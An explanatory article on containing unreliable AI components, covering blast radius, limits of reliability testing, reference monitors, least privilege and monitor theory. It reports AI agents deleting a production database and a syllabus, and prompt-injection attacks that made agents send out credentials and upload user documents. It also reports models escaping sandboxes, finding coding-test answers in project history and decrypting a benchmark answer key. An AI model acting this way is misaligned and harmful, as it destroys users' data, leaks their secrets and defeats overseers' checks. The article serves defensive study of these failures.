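# Containment and capability control for unreliable AI components

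## What is containment, and how does it differ from making a component reliable?

Containment is the engineering practice of limiting what one component of a system can affect, whatever that component does. In a system that uses AI, the contained component is usually an AI model or the software that acts on the model's output. Engineers can contain a component without trusting it. They put a boundary around it, which is a limit enforced by something outside the component, such as an operating system, a network filter, or a separate safety circuit. They then design the rest of the system on the assumption that the component will sometimes go wrong.

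Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that acts through tools, to tidy its files. Its tool is a program that can move, rename and delete documents. The company could let the agent delete anything on its servers, or it could restrict the agent to a single folder and have a separate machine copy that folder every night to a place the agent cannot reach. Suppose that under either arrangement the agent deletes something it should have kept once in every thousand jobs. At fifty jobs a day, that is one bad deletion about every twenty working days. With full rights, the worst such deletion would destroy the accounts, the contracts and, if they are on the same servers, the backups. With access to one folder, the company would lose at most a day's work on that folder. A better model that erred once in ten thousand jobs would make a bad deletion only about every two hundred working days, but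 the worst case under full rights would be as bad as before.

Some companies do give AI agents broad permissions. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small car-rental software firm, in a single request to the firm's cloud provider, according to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used an access token meant for a limited function but carrying broad permissions, that the provider's system asked for no confirmation, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. The provider later restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. A more careful model would have been less likely to delete the database, while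 a narrower token or a backup stored elsewhere would have limited the damage if the model still made the mistake.

### Reliability and safety

The standard engineering definition, which *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) repeats, calls a system or part reliable to the extent that it does what it is required to do, over a set period and under conditions specified in advance. The textbook chapter *Safety* calls a system safe if it prevents accidents, meaning unplanned events that cause harm. Engineers can measure a part's reliability on a test bench, but not its safety, because whether a mistake hurts anyone depends on what surrounds the part. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, therefore treats safety as a property that only whole systems have. Much of the literature that applies safety engineering to AI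 starts from Leveson's work.

Her example of a pressure tank, which *Safety* retells, shows that a more reliable component is not always safer. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and explode more violently. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises can make the tank safer, even with thinner walls.

A system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, gives the likeliest explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The sensors in the landing legs typically gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it and the software's designers did not allow for it. The software probably treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines at 40 metres, and the craft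 hit the ground at 22 metres per second. Leveson found that the components in the accidents she studied had mostly worked as specified, but their combined behaviour had been disastrous. A component's good record in one system also does not show that it will be safe in another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recall that Boeing offered regulators a subsystem's successful service in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The airliner differed in ways that nobody had explained to its pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

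An unreliable part can equally sit in a safe system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, offers AI weather prediction in aviation. Wrong forecasts cost money, but live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Jeffrey Snover's blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* has a starker case, an application whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However able the model inside, it can do nothing except pick a label. (The small number of outputs is not quite what makes this safe. A model that could output only "launch" or "don't launch" would be alarming if someone had wired it to a missile. The hot-dog labels are harmless because nothing dangerous acts on them.)

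The same reasoning sets a limit on containment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action, although no single component appears to have failed. A boundary around the model would have let the output through because it was ordinary advice. Kroll and colleagues go further and criticise filters and guardrails along with most other technical safety work. They argue that such measures add or improve components, while safety depends just as much on incentives, maintenance and accountability. This is a fair warning against relying on a boundary alone. It is a weaker objection to boundaries themselves, because deciding who may issue a token and where to keep backups is the kind of organisational choice they want people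 to take seriously.

### Likelihood and size of harm

Engineers commonly rank risks by multiplying how likely a failure is by how much harm it does:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{failure}) \times E[\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}]$$

Expected harm is the chance of a failure multiplied by the average harm when one happens. Work on a model's reliability reduces the chance of failure, while containment reduces the average harm. Containment doesn't change the component's error rate, though a boundary that blocks forbidden actions will make some errors harmless.

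Containment also limits the worst harm a component can do, which an average does not capture. This limit is usually called the blast radius, meaning the most damage a component could do with the access it has. Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* likewise divides risk into the likelihood of failure and the blast radius. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius grows as models become more able and receive more access. The engineers write that twelve months earlier they would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, but that such access is now routine.

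*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to score agents. The score is one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does, with severity ranging from 0.25 for the mildest violations to 1 for the worst. The paper includes this score in reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability, so the terminology is not settled. An agent that behaves well in 99 tasks out of 100 and does catastrophic harm in the remaining one would score 0.99, and partly because an average can hide such failures, the paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability figure. In its tests on simulated customer service, the newest models broke rules markedly less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare but did occur.

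One difficulty with such a score is that it treats severity as a property of the agent, when the severity of an unwanted deletion also depends on whether a copy exists elsewhere. The same mistake by the same model would deserve a higher weight in the company that granted full rights than in the company that granted access to a single folder.

A company can also try to limit the damage by having a person approve each action. Anthropic did this with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that users approved roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. Human approval is a form of supervision, so it depends on the supervisor's attention, while a boundary holds whether or not anyone is watching. Anthropic's engineers note, though, that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight. That is a reasonable trade if the boundary holds, but a bad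 one if people have only assumed that it does.

### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, distinguish two design requirements, that an AI component be safe and that people use it safely. They argue that requiring the component itself to be safe creates two problems. Engineers struggle to demonstrate that a large neural network is safe, because testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that critical systems need. The constraints they impose to make the demonstration possible also remove much of what made the network useful.

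Winther and Fredriksen give the example of a car with cameras and AI image analysis. The car could use the AI for adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assist and collision avoidance. Only lane assist and collision avoidance are safety functions, and both can work without AI. A cable in the road surface can guide the car along its lane, and radar or lidar with simple rules can prevent collisions. If the AI in the cruise control then misbehaves, the collision-avoidance system steps in, and the result is a jerky ride and complaints to the manufacturer. In their terms, the AI has become a reliability problem, which usually demands much less rigorous proof than a safety problem.

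The argument depends on the safety function being independent of the AI. If a plant already has such a function, engineers who add an AI controller need to show only that the new parts cannot interfere with it. Otherwise, a monitor and a conventional backup controller must keep the process safe themselves, and whether they can depends on how fast it can become dangerous. The car example also favors the argument, since laying a cable under every road moves the expense from the model to the highway budget. Winther and Fredriksen concede that they have simplified the case and that AI may be the only realistic option for some tasks, including autonomous driving.

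Turning AI failures into interruptions helps only where an interruption is safe. A nuclear plant can rely on shutdown as a primary safety measure, as Leveson points out, but an aircraft cannot always shut its systems down. The file-tidying agent easily meets this condition because if it stops, the files stay untidy.

### Sandboxes, capability control and defence in depth

A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, network connections and system functions a program can use. An agent inside a sandbox can attempt any command, but the surrounding software blocks those that reach outside it. Sandboxing is one of several ways to contain a component. Another is to grant the component only narrow permissions.

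Capability control, a term from writing on advanced AI, means limiting what a system can do rather than shaping its goals. Sandboxing a model is one way to do this, and never connecting it to the payment system is another.

Defence in depth means using several protective layers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. It can combine several means of containment with efforts to improve the model. Nuclear engineers rely on it heavily. Leveson explains that, in their designs, an accident requires a disturbance in the process, a failure of the protection system and a failure of the physical barriers. The engineers treat these events as statistically independent because the layers work on different physical principles. She adds that replacing physical devices with software invalidates this assumption of independence. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, the main and backup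 guidance computers both shut themselves down, as designed, when they received the same unexpected input. Extra layers therefore add less protection when one event can defeat several of them.

The word "capability" is confusing in this field because it has three meanings. Most writers on AI use it for a model's skill, as in "the capabilities of the latest models", though "ability" is less ambiguous. In "capability control", it means what a system can bring about, which depends on access as well as skill. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use; the term "capability token" distinguishes this meaning from the others. A very able model that holds no capability tokens can do little. Anthropic uses the word for skill and also, in the phrase "capability grant", for permission. The phrase describes an entry on an allowlist, which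 is a list of the only destinations or actions a system permits. Allowing an agent to contact a website, for example, grants it every function the website offers.

### What a boundary must withstand

The simplest source of failure is error. Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that an agent asked to renumber pages deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the task didn't require deleting anything. Because such errors aren't directed at a boundary's weak points, a boundary with a small gap may withstand thousands of them.

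Manipulation by an outsider is harder to withstand, because the outsider looks for weaknesses. An error rate measured in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. The typical attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, file or message that the model will read, and the model follows that text instead of its user's wishes. On one benchmark that Anthropic cites, single attempts against its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers could adapt and try a hundred times, the success rate rose to between 5 and 6%.

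The third source of failure is a model that pursues its assigned task by forbidden means. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a job, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. No outsider was involved, and these were not simple slips. Anthropic's engineers observe that more able models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid.

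Anthropic's categories are slightly different, with misuse by the user, careless or malicious, counted as a separate source. In practice the sources overlap. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, one of the company's researchers tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from an outsider but arrived through a legitimate user, defences that judge a request by the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only the environment could have stopped the agent, with network controls that block the transfer and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of its reach. Neither measure depends on knowing whether the agent made a mistake, followed an outsider's instruction or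 took a shortcut.

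## Why not rely on making the AI component reliable?

If a model almost never made a harmful mistake, a company could give it broad access without a containment boundary. The company would first need evidence that the model is that reliable. Engineers can gather such evidence for moderately rare failures, but for the very rare failures that matter in critical systems, testing alone would take impractically long.

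### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose engineers run a component for $n$ hours and it never fails. If its true failure rate is $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Engineers usually take as their upper bound the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

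A thousand hours of testing without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the component fails less than about once in 333 hours. Airliner regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, it would take about 34 years.

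This argument originated in two papers from 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing ten copies would wait about 114,000 years on average to see a single failure. Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could shorten the testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. They fitted trends to six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the trends held, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

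Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should expect after $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for a further $t$ hours without failing is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours thus has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and one chance in eleven of running for another 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini also explained why continued debugging improves reliability less and less. Testing exposes the most frequently triggered faults first, so later fixes remove faults that seldom caused failures. In the test records of one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

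Airliners do get certified, however. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that aircraft engineers don't rely on testing alone. They know how conventional software works, and can argue from its design and verification that it probably contains no critical fault. If they are 95% confident of this, $n$ hours of testing without failure support a prediction of about $10n$ more. Ten thousand hours of testing can then justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and the record from that service can justify the next period. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to supply this prior confidence, so its developers may not be justified in using the tenfold multiplier.

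None of this sets one numerical limit for every system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers finding such a limit in their earlier paper. They added that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, although engineers must then consider whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct. Many uses need only modest reliability. To show that the file-tidying agent makes fewer than one bad deletion in 10,000 jobs, a company would need about 30,000 jobs without a bad deletion, which it could run on copies of its files.

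### Inputs that someone else chooses

These calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs the component will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert it into a figure for a different environment. A bridge builder can load the bridge more heavily than traffic ever will and infer that it will carry ordinary traffic. That kind of inference doesn't work for software, because a small change in the input can produce a completely different output.

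Test results can be a poor guide to how a model will behave under attack, because an attacker deliberately chooses inputs unlike the test sample. Suppose one input in a billion makes a model misbehave. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, and it might never turn up in ordinary use. But an attacker who finds that input can make the model fail every time by sending it repeatedly.

Large numbers of test attacks can mislead for a related reason. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. Resisting a thousand near-copies is closer to passing one trial than a thousand, so the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply.

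Developers also change the component itself. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that only a long period of operation afterwards restores confidence. Retraining a model changes far more than fixing a few lines of code. The old model's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that someone can show the two behave alike.

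### How often models' own defences fail now

Models have become much harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. Strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. In May 2026, Anthropic reported rates for the later Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% for single attempts and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Both sets of figures come from Gray Swan's tests, but the tests may have differed.

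The older figures also show how an average can mislead. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that attacks failed in some scenarios however often they were repeated and succeeded easily in others. A company that uses the model in a way that resembles the easily attacked scenarios will do worse than the average.

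Newer results are better still, at least those reported by developers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. However, by the $3/n$ rule, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, even if the scenarios are independent and representative.

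In OpenAI's tests, its models were much more vulnerable to instructions hidden in material they read than to attacks typed directly into the chat. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and similar sources succeeded 3.77% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October results for a successor, which work out to 0.01% and 2.87%. Hidden instructions are the greater worry for agents because much of their work is reading material that strangers can write.

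Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download, 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reasonably concludes that a model's standing depends heavily on which failure the testers look for.

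Developers can add a second model that reviews the first one's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks commands before they run. Anthropic reports that the classifier misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic's engineers present it as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

Even a low failure rate adds up over many actions. If each action fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ actions is

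$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$, so an agent that fails on average once in a thousand actions has a 63% chance of failing at least once over a thousand actions. To push that chance below 1%, developers would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000, and roughly 300,000 representative tests without a failure to show it. The 0.1% for Opus 4.7 is a rate per attack, not per ordinary action, so it gives 63% only for an agent that faces a thousand separate attacks. Real failures are seldom independent. When they cluster, an agent is more likely to complete a thousand actions without a failure, but a bad run contains several failures close together.

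### The case for treating the model as untrusted

Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in safety-critical computing, conclude that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted black box, check it from outside, and rest any claim of safety on the checker rather than the model. In their view, engineers can vouch for a critical property only if they understand almost completely what the parts responsible for it do, and why. Training produces a network that works on its training examples, but its developers can't explain why, and testing can't make up for the missing understanding. With an outside check, any model may fly a drone that must stay within a certain block of airspace, provided that a conventional navigation system monitors the drone's position and can take over. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, which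 tries to establish confidence in the model itself.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem. Following a distinction drawn by Winther and Fredriksen, they urge engineers to use AI safely rather than pursue safe AI. They reason that a language model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare, and that further training will always leave some behind. This is a good reason not to stake lives on training, but training is still worth continuing because removing many rare defects lowers the overall failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves describe such improvements as "welcome and necessary", though insufficient.

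Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position by considering misuse. In a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, they argue that whether an output is harmful depends on context the model usually lacks. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing a product or phishing for passwords. They therefore want the main defences against misuse placed outside the model.

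Safety engineers know this problem from physical products. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it must limit its force around frail people who move unpredictably. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need a sure way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. A car-industry standard lets engineers analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. But one of the three advised on an analysis like this for an electric motor, and found that covering every possible arrangement of motors and wheels was harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

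Moving the defence outside the model doesn't by itself supply the missing context. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a guard over a model asked to rewrite a text. The guard can't tell whether the user is a non-native speaker improving an essay or a student disguising a copied one. An outside check helps most when its operator sees something the model doesn't. For example, an email provider can see when one account sends the same message to 50,000 strangers.

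Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan also leaves out resistance to hijacking, which does carry over with a model from one system to another. A company that replaces a model with a 2.3% hijack rate with one that has a 94.3% rate makes its system more dangerous, even if it changes nothing else. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that a company that hosts an open model itself wants to know that the model has reasonable alignment built in.

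### What a boundary leaves to the model

The reply to Bloomfield and Rushby starts from the limits of what a boundary can check. Software can compare a destination with an allowlist or a payment with a ceiling, but it can't enforce a rule such as "do not mislead the customer", because no list of permitted actions expresses it. An agent that answers a company's email might promise a refund the company doesn't owe, and the message would pass every technical check. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that, for agents that do general office work, correctness is hard to specify and check, yet failures can have serious consequences.

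An agent also needs authority to be useful, so restricting it far enough removes the reason for having it. Anthropic's engineers say that a coding agent without access to the user's files, command line and network is of limited use. Code that Claude runs in a temporary container on the company's own servers can do very little damage, but for the same reason it can do much less for the user.

Any authority the AI component still has can be abused. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could make its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed, but the documents left through Anthropic's own service, which the agent had to reach in order to work. Anthropic's engineers fixed the boundary, which now rejects the attacker's credentials. A model that ignored instructions planted in a file would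 also have stopped this attack before any document moved, although the engineers concluded that the model could not have helped.

An agent's own conduct is often the only protection against harm from actions it is permitted to take. If one in a thousand of those actions does some harm, a more reliable model will lower that rate, but a tighter boundary can lower it only by removing permissions the job requires. For a company with many agents, these small harms could add up to more damage over a year than the rare disaster that the boundary prevents.

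Containment also depends on reliable AI when the guards themselves need AI. A guard on a self-driving car must recognise a pedestrian before it can reject a path that would hit them, and simpler sensors support only crude measures such as emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such cases need both containment and reliable AI, and suggest applying research on trustworthy models to the guard's perception.

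They make two larger concessions. They find that general rules built into a guard can't assure the safety of a general-purpose model, because the guard would need an accurate picture of every situation in which people use the model. They also consider it infeasible to guard artificial general intelligence (a system that matches or exceeds people across most tasks), and in 2024 they turned instead to aligning its goals with human ones. A year later they called for an end to aligning models, which is hard to reconcile with their 2024 position, although they regarded artificial general intelligence as a long way off.

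Model developers concede at least as much. OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's engineers write that protection in the model will never be completely effective, and advise designers to build containment first and shape the model's behaviour second. Both camps would therefore use both methods, but they still disagree about how much of a safety claim may rest on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument when a failure would be catastrophic and must be rarer than any test can show, but they have no comparable answer for errors like the mistaken refund.

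## Which harms can a boundary rule out, and which can it not?

A boundary can enforce only some rules, and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely what many of them are. Most of the theory is decades older than AI agents. It started with computers shared by several people, some of whom might be hostile.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified work on the same machines, for users with different security clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, concluded that no commercial system could do this safely. The panel worried that a malicious user with a legitimate account could write programs to take over the machine, so it assumed that any user's program might be hostile. Engineers now make the same assumption about an AI model when they treat it as untrusted.

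The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a program, a file or a device against a list of what each user's programs may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

- No program can tamper with it, since a program that could rewrite the check could turn it off.
- It runs on every access. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and must be as trustworthy as the monitor.
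- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs read from and wrote to devices by calling the operating system, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system could not itself count as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Anderson didn't think test attacks could replace that analysis. Every known team of hired attackers had broken into its target, and if a team ever failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

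Today's agents have similar weaknesses. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the software that carries out its tool calls to an operating system's kernel, the privileged core that controls access to everything else. The paper examines OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own machines, and three similar agents. In all four, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code might also reach the controls. The agents' text files usually included security instructions for the model. Only the model applies these, so text it reads later can override them. Such instructions fail all three of Anderson's requirements, because outsiders can undermine them, they don't reliably apply to every action, and nobody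 can fully analyse the model that interprets them.

Even a perfect reference monitor depends on things outside it. Anderson's panel assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the machine, and that the hardware works. The monitor's programmers must also be trustworthy, because they could leave a backdoor.

### Deciding what to permit

A reference monitor enforces whatever list it is given, even a carelessly written one. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course. Three of these principles matter most for AI agents.

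The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error, which is the idea behind the blast radius. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database violated this principle.

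A system with fail-safe defaults refuses everything except what someone has explicitly permitted, as an allowlist does. If an engineer forgets to permit something users need, the users will soon complain. If the engineer instead lists what is prohibited and forgets something, the system appears to work until somebody uses the gap. Fail-safe defaults are especially useful with capable models, which are good at finding such gaps.

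Complete mediation is Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every access. Saltzer and Schroeder extended it to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and warned designers about systems that remember earlier approvals to save time. If a company withdraws an agent's access to a folder at noon but the system still relies on an approval from that morning, the agent can keep writing there.

### Guarantees that hold whatever the component does

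In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a small trusted kernel could guarantee properties other than security. He concluded that a kernel can guarantee that a system will not commit certain "faults of commission", which means doing things it should not do.

A kernel controls other programs by withholding operations from them. If it provides no way to open a valve while a pump is running, and no other way exists, then no program can open the valve at that time. But while the kernel can let a program close the valve, it can't make the program close it when it should.

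Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's condition as a formula:

$$\forall \alpha \in op^{*}:\; P(\alpha)$$

Here $op^{*}$ is the set of all sequences of operations, inside or outside the kernel, and $P$ is the property the engineers want. The formula requires $P$ to hold after every possible sequence, including one that a malicious programmer would choose. Engineers who prove this need no evidence about how often the untrusted software fails, so the limits of testing don't matter for $P$. But the kernel must control everything that $P$ refers to.

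Ammann's example is a set of traffic lights. The most important rule is that at least one of any two conflicting directions has a red light. The controller's source code can exceed ten megabytes, but only the small kernel needs rigorous proof. The kernel blocks any command that would turn a light green too early, whichever part of the controller issued it. It can't prevent a short circuit from lighting two green lamps at once, because it doesn't control the wiring. Real traffic lights therefore also have a separate hardware unit that checks the signals. That unit enforces only a general minimum delay of 2.6 seconds before conflicting traffic gets a green light. If an engineer has set a six-second delay at a junction, the hardware unit would allow a change after five seconds, but the kernel would block it.

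Leaving every light red forever would also satisfy the rule about conflicting directions. Ammann says that a kernel addresses only whether the controller is safe, not whether it does its job. But he also counts interruption of service as a safety concern at a junction, so a kernel that enforces only this rule covers only part of what he means by safety.

### Safety and liveness

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a more general account of what such mechanisms can do. It covers any monitor that follows a program step by step and halts it if its next step would break a rule, as reference monitors, security kernels and firewalls do. The monitor's decision can depend on the program's past steps and its next one, but not on what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

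Schneider found that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property, such as "the agent never writes outside its folder", requires that some bad thing never happens. Every violation has a first bad moment, in this case the first write outside the folder, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo it. A liveness property, such as "the agent eventually files every document", requires that some good thing eventually happens. The monitor can never declare a violation of this property, because however long the agent has delayed, it might still file the documents later.

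Let $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ mean that a run $\sigma$ is acceptable. A halting monitor judges each run on its own, and the rule must meet two further conditions:

$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma:\ \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$$

$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$$

In the first formula, $\tau$ is a partial run and $\tau\sigma$ is the same run with $\sigma$ added. If a partial run is unacceptable, no continuation can make it acceptable. A program may stop at any point, so if a monitor allowed an unacceptable partial run because later steps could make it acceptable, the program might stop before reaching those steps. In the second formula, $\sigma[..i]$ means the first $i$ steps of the run $\sigma$. Every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps, or there would be no point at which the monitor should halt it.

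In one of Schneider's examples, from online commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything except delivering the service once a customer has paid. It can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop. Similarly, a monitor can prevent an AI agent from doing anything except its job, but it can't guarantee that the agent will do the job.

Monitors can't enforce every safety property either. The rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a shared resource is a safety property, because a violation has a clear first moment, when the wait passes ten seconds. But a monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit. The difference matters for physical systems because a vehicle or a chemical process carries on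 after the software controlling it has stopped.

Engineers can also analyse a program before running it and prove that it will never break a rule. Schneider excludes these methods from his result. They might work for short programs that an agent writes, but no method can decide for every program whether it will break a rule, and the neural network that writes the code is much harder to analyse.

### No sending after reading

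Schneider's simplest example is a rule to stop a program from leaking files: after the program has read any file, it may not send messages. The monitor is an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a set of states and moves between them as events occur. This one needs only two states:

| Current state | The program tries to read a file | The program tries to send a message | The program tries anything else |
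|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and move to "File read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt the program | Allow |

Suppose an agent sends two messages, reads a file, does some arithmetic and reads another file. The monitor allows all five steps and finishes in the state "File read". If the agent instead sends a message, reads a file, does some arithmetic and then tries to send a second message, the monitor halts it before that message leaves. An ordinary list of permissions can't express this rule, because permission to send depends on whether the agent has already read a file, and the list has no record of earlier steps.

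The monitor works only if the program can't alter the recorded state, which is Anderson's tamper-proof requirement again. The designers must also identify every way of sending a message or reading a file, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. For example, an agent sends a message when it saves a document to a folder that is automatically copied to the internet, even if the designers didn't list this as a way of sending one.

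The rule also blocks much harmless work. For example, an agent that has read a user's calendar can't then email a colleague to propose a meeting. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser one too, but may forbid acceptable runs, and that in the extreme case the monitor forbids every run.

### Monitors that change what a program does

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors called edit automata, which, as well as halting a program, can suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert actions of their own. Such a monitor could block an agent's attempt to delete a file while letting the rest of the job go ahead, or add a log entry before each payment.

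Bauer, Ligatti and Walker argued in *More Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can change a program's actions, whereas Schneider saw no material difference between replacing a forbidden step and halting the program. Suppose a transfer between two accounts consists of a debit followed by a credit, and the rule is that no run may end with only one of them done. This rule isn't a safety property, because a run that has reached only the debit is unacceptable if it stops there but becomes acceptable when the credit follows. A monitor that can only halt the program must either forbid the debit, which makes transfers impossible, or allow it and risk the credit never coming. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold back the debit until the program requests the credit, and then carry out both.

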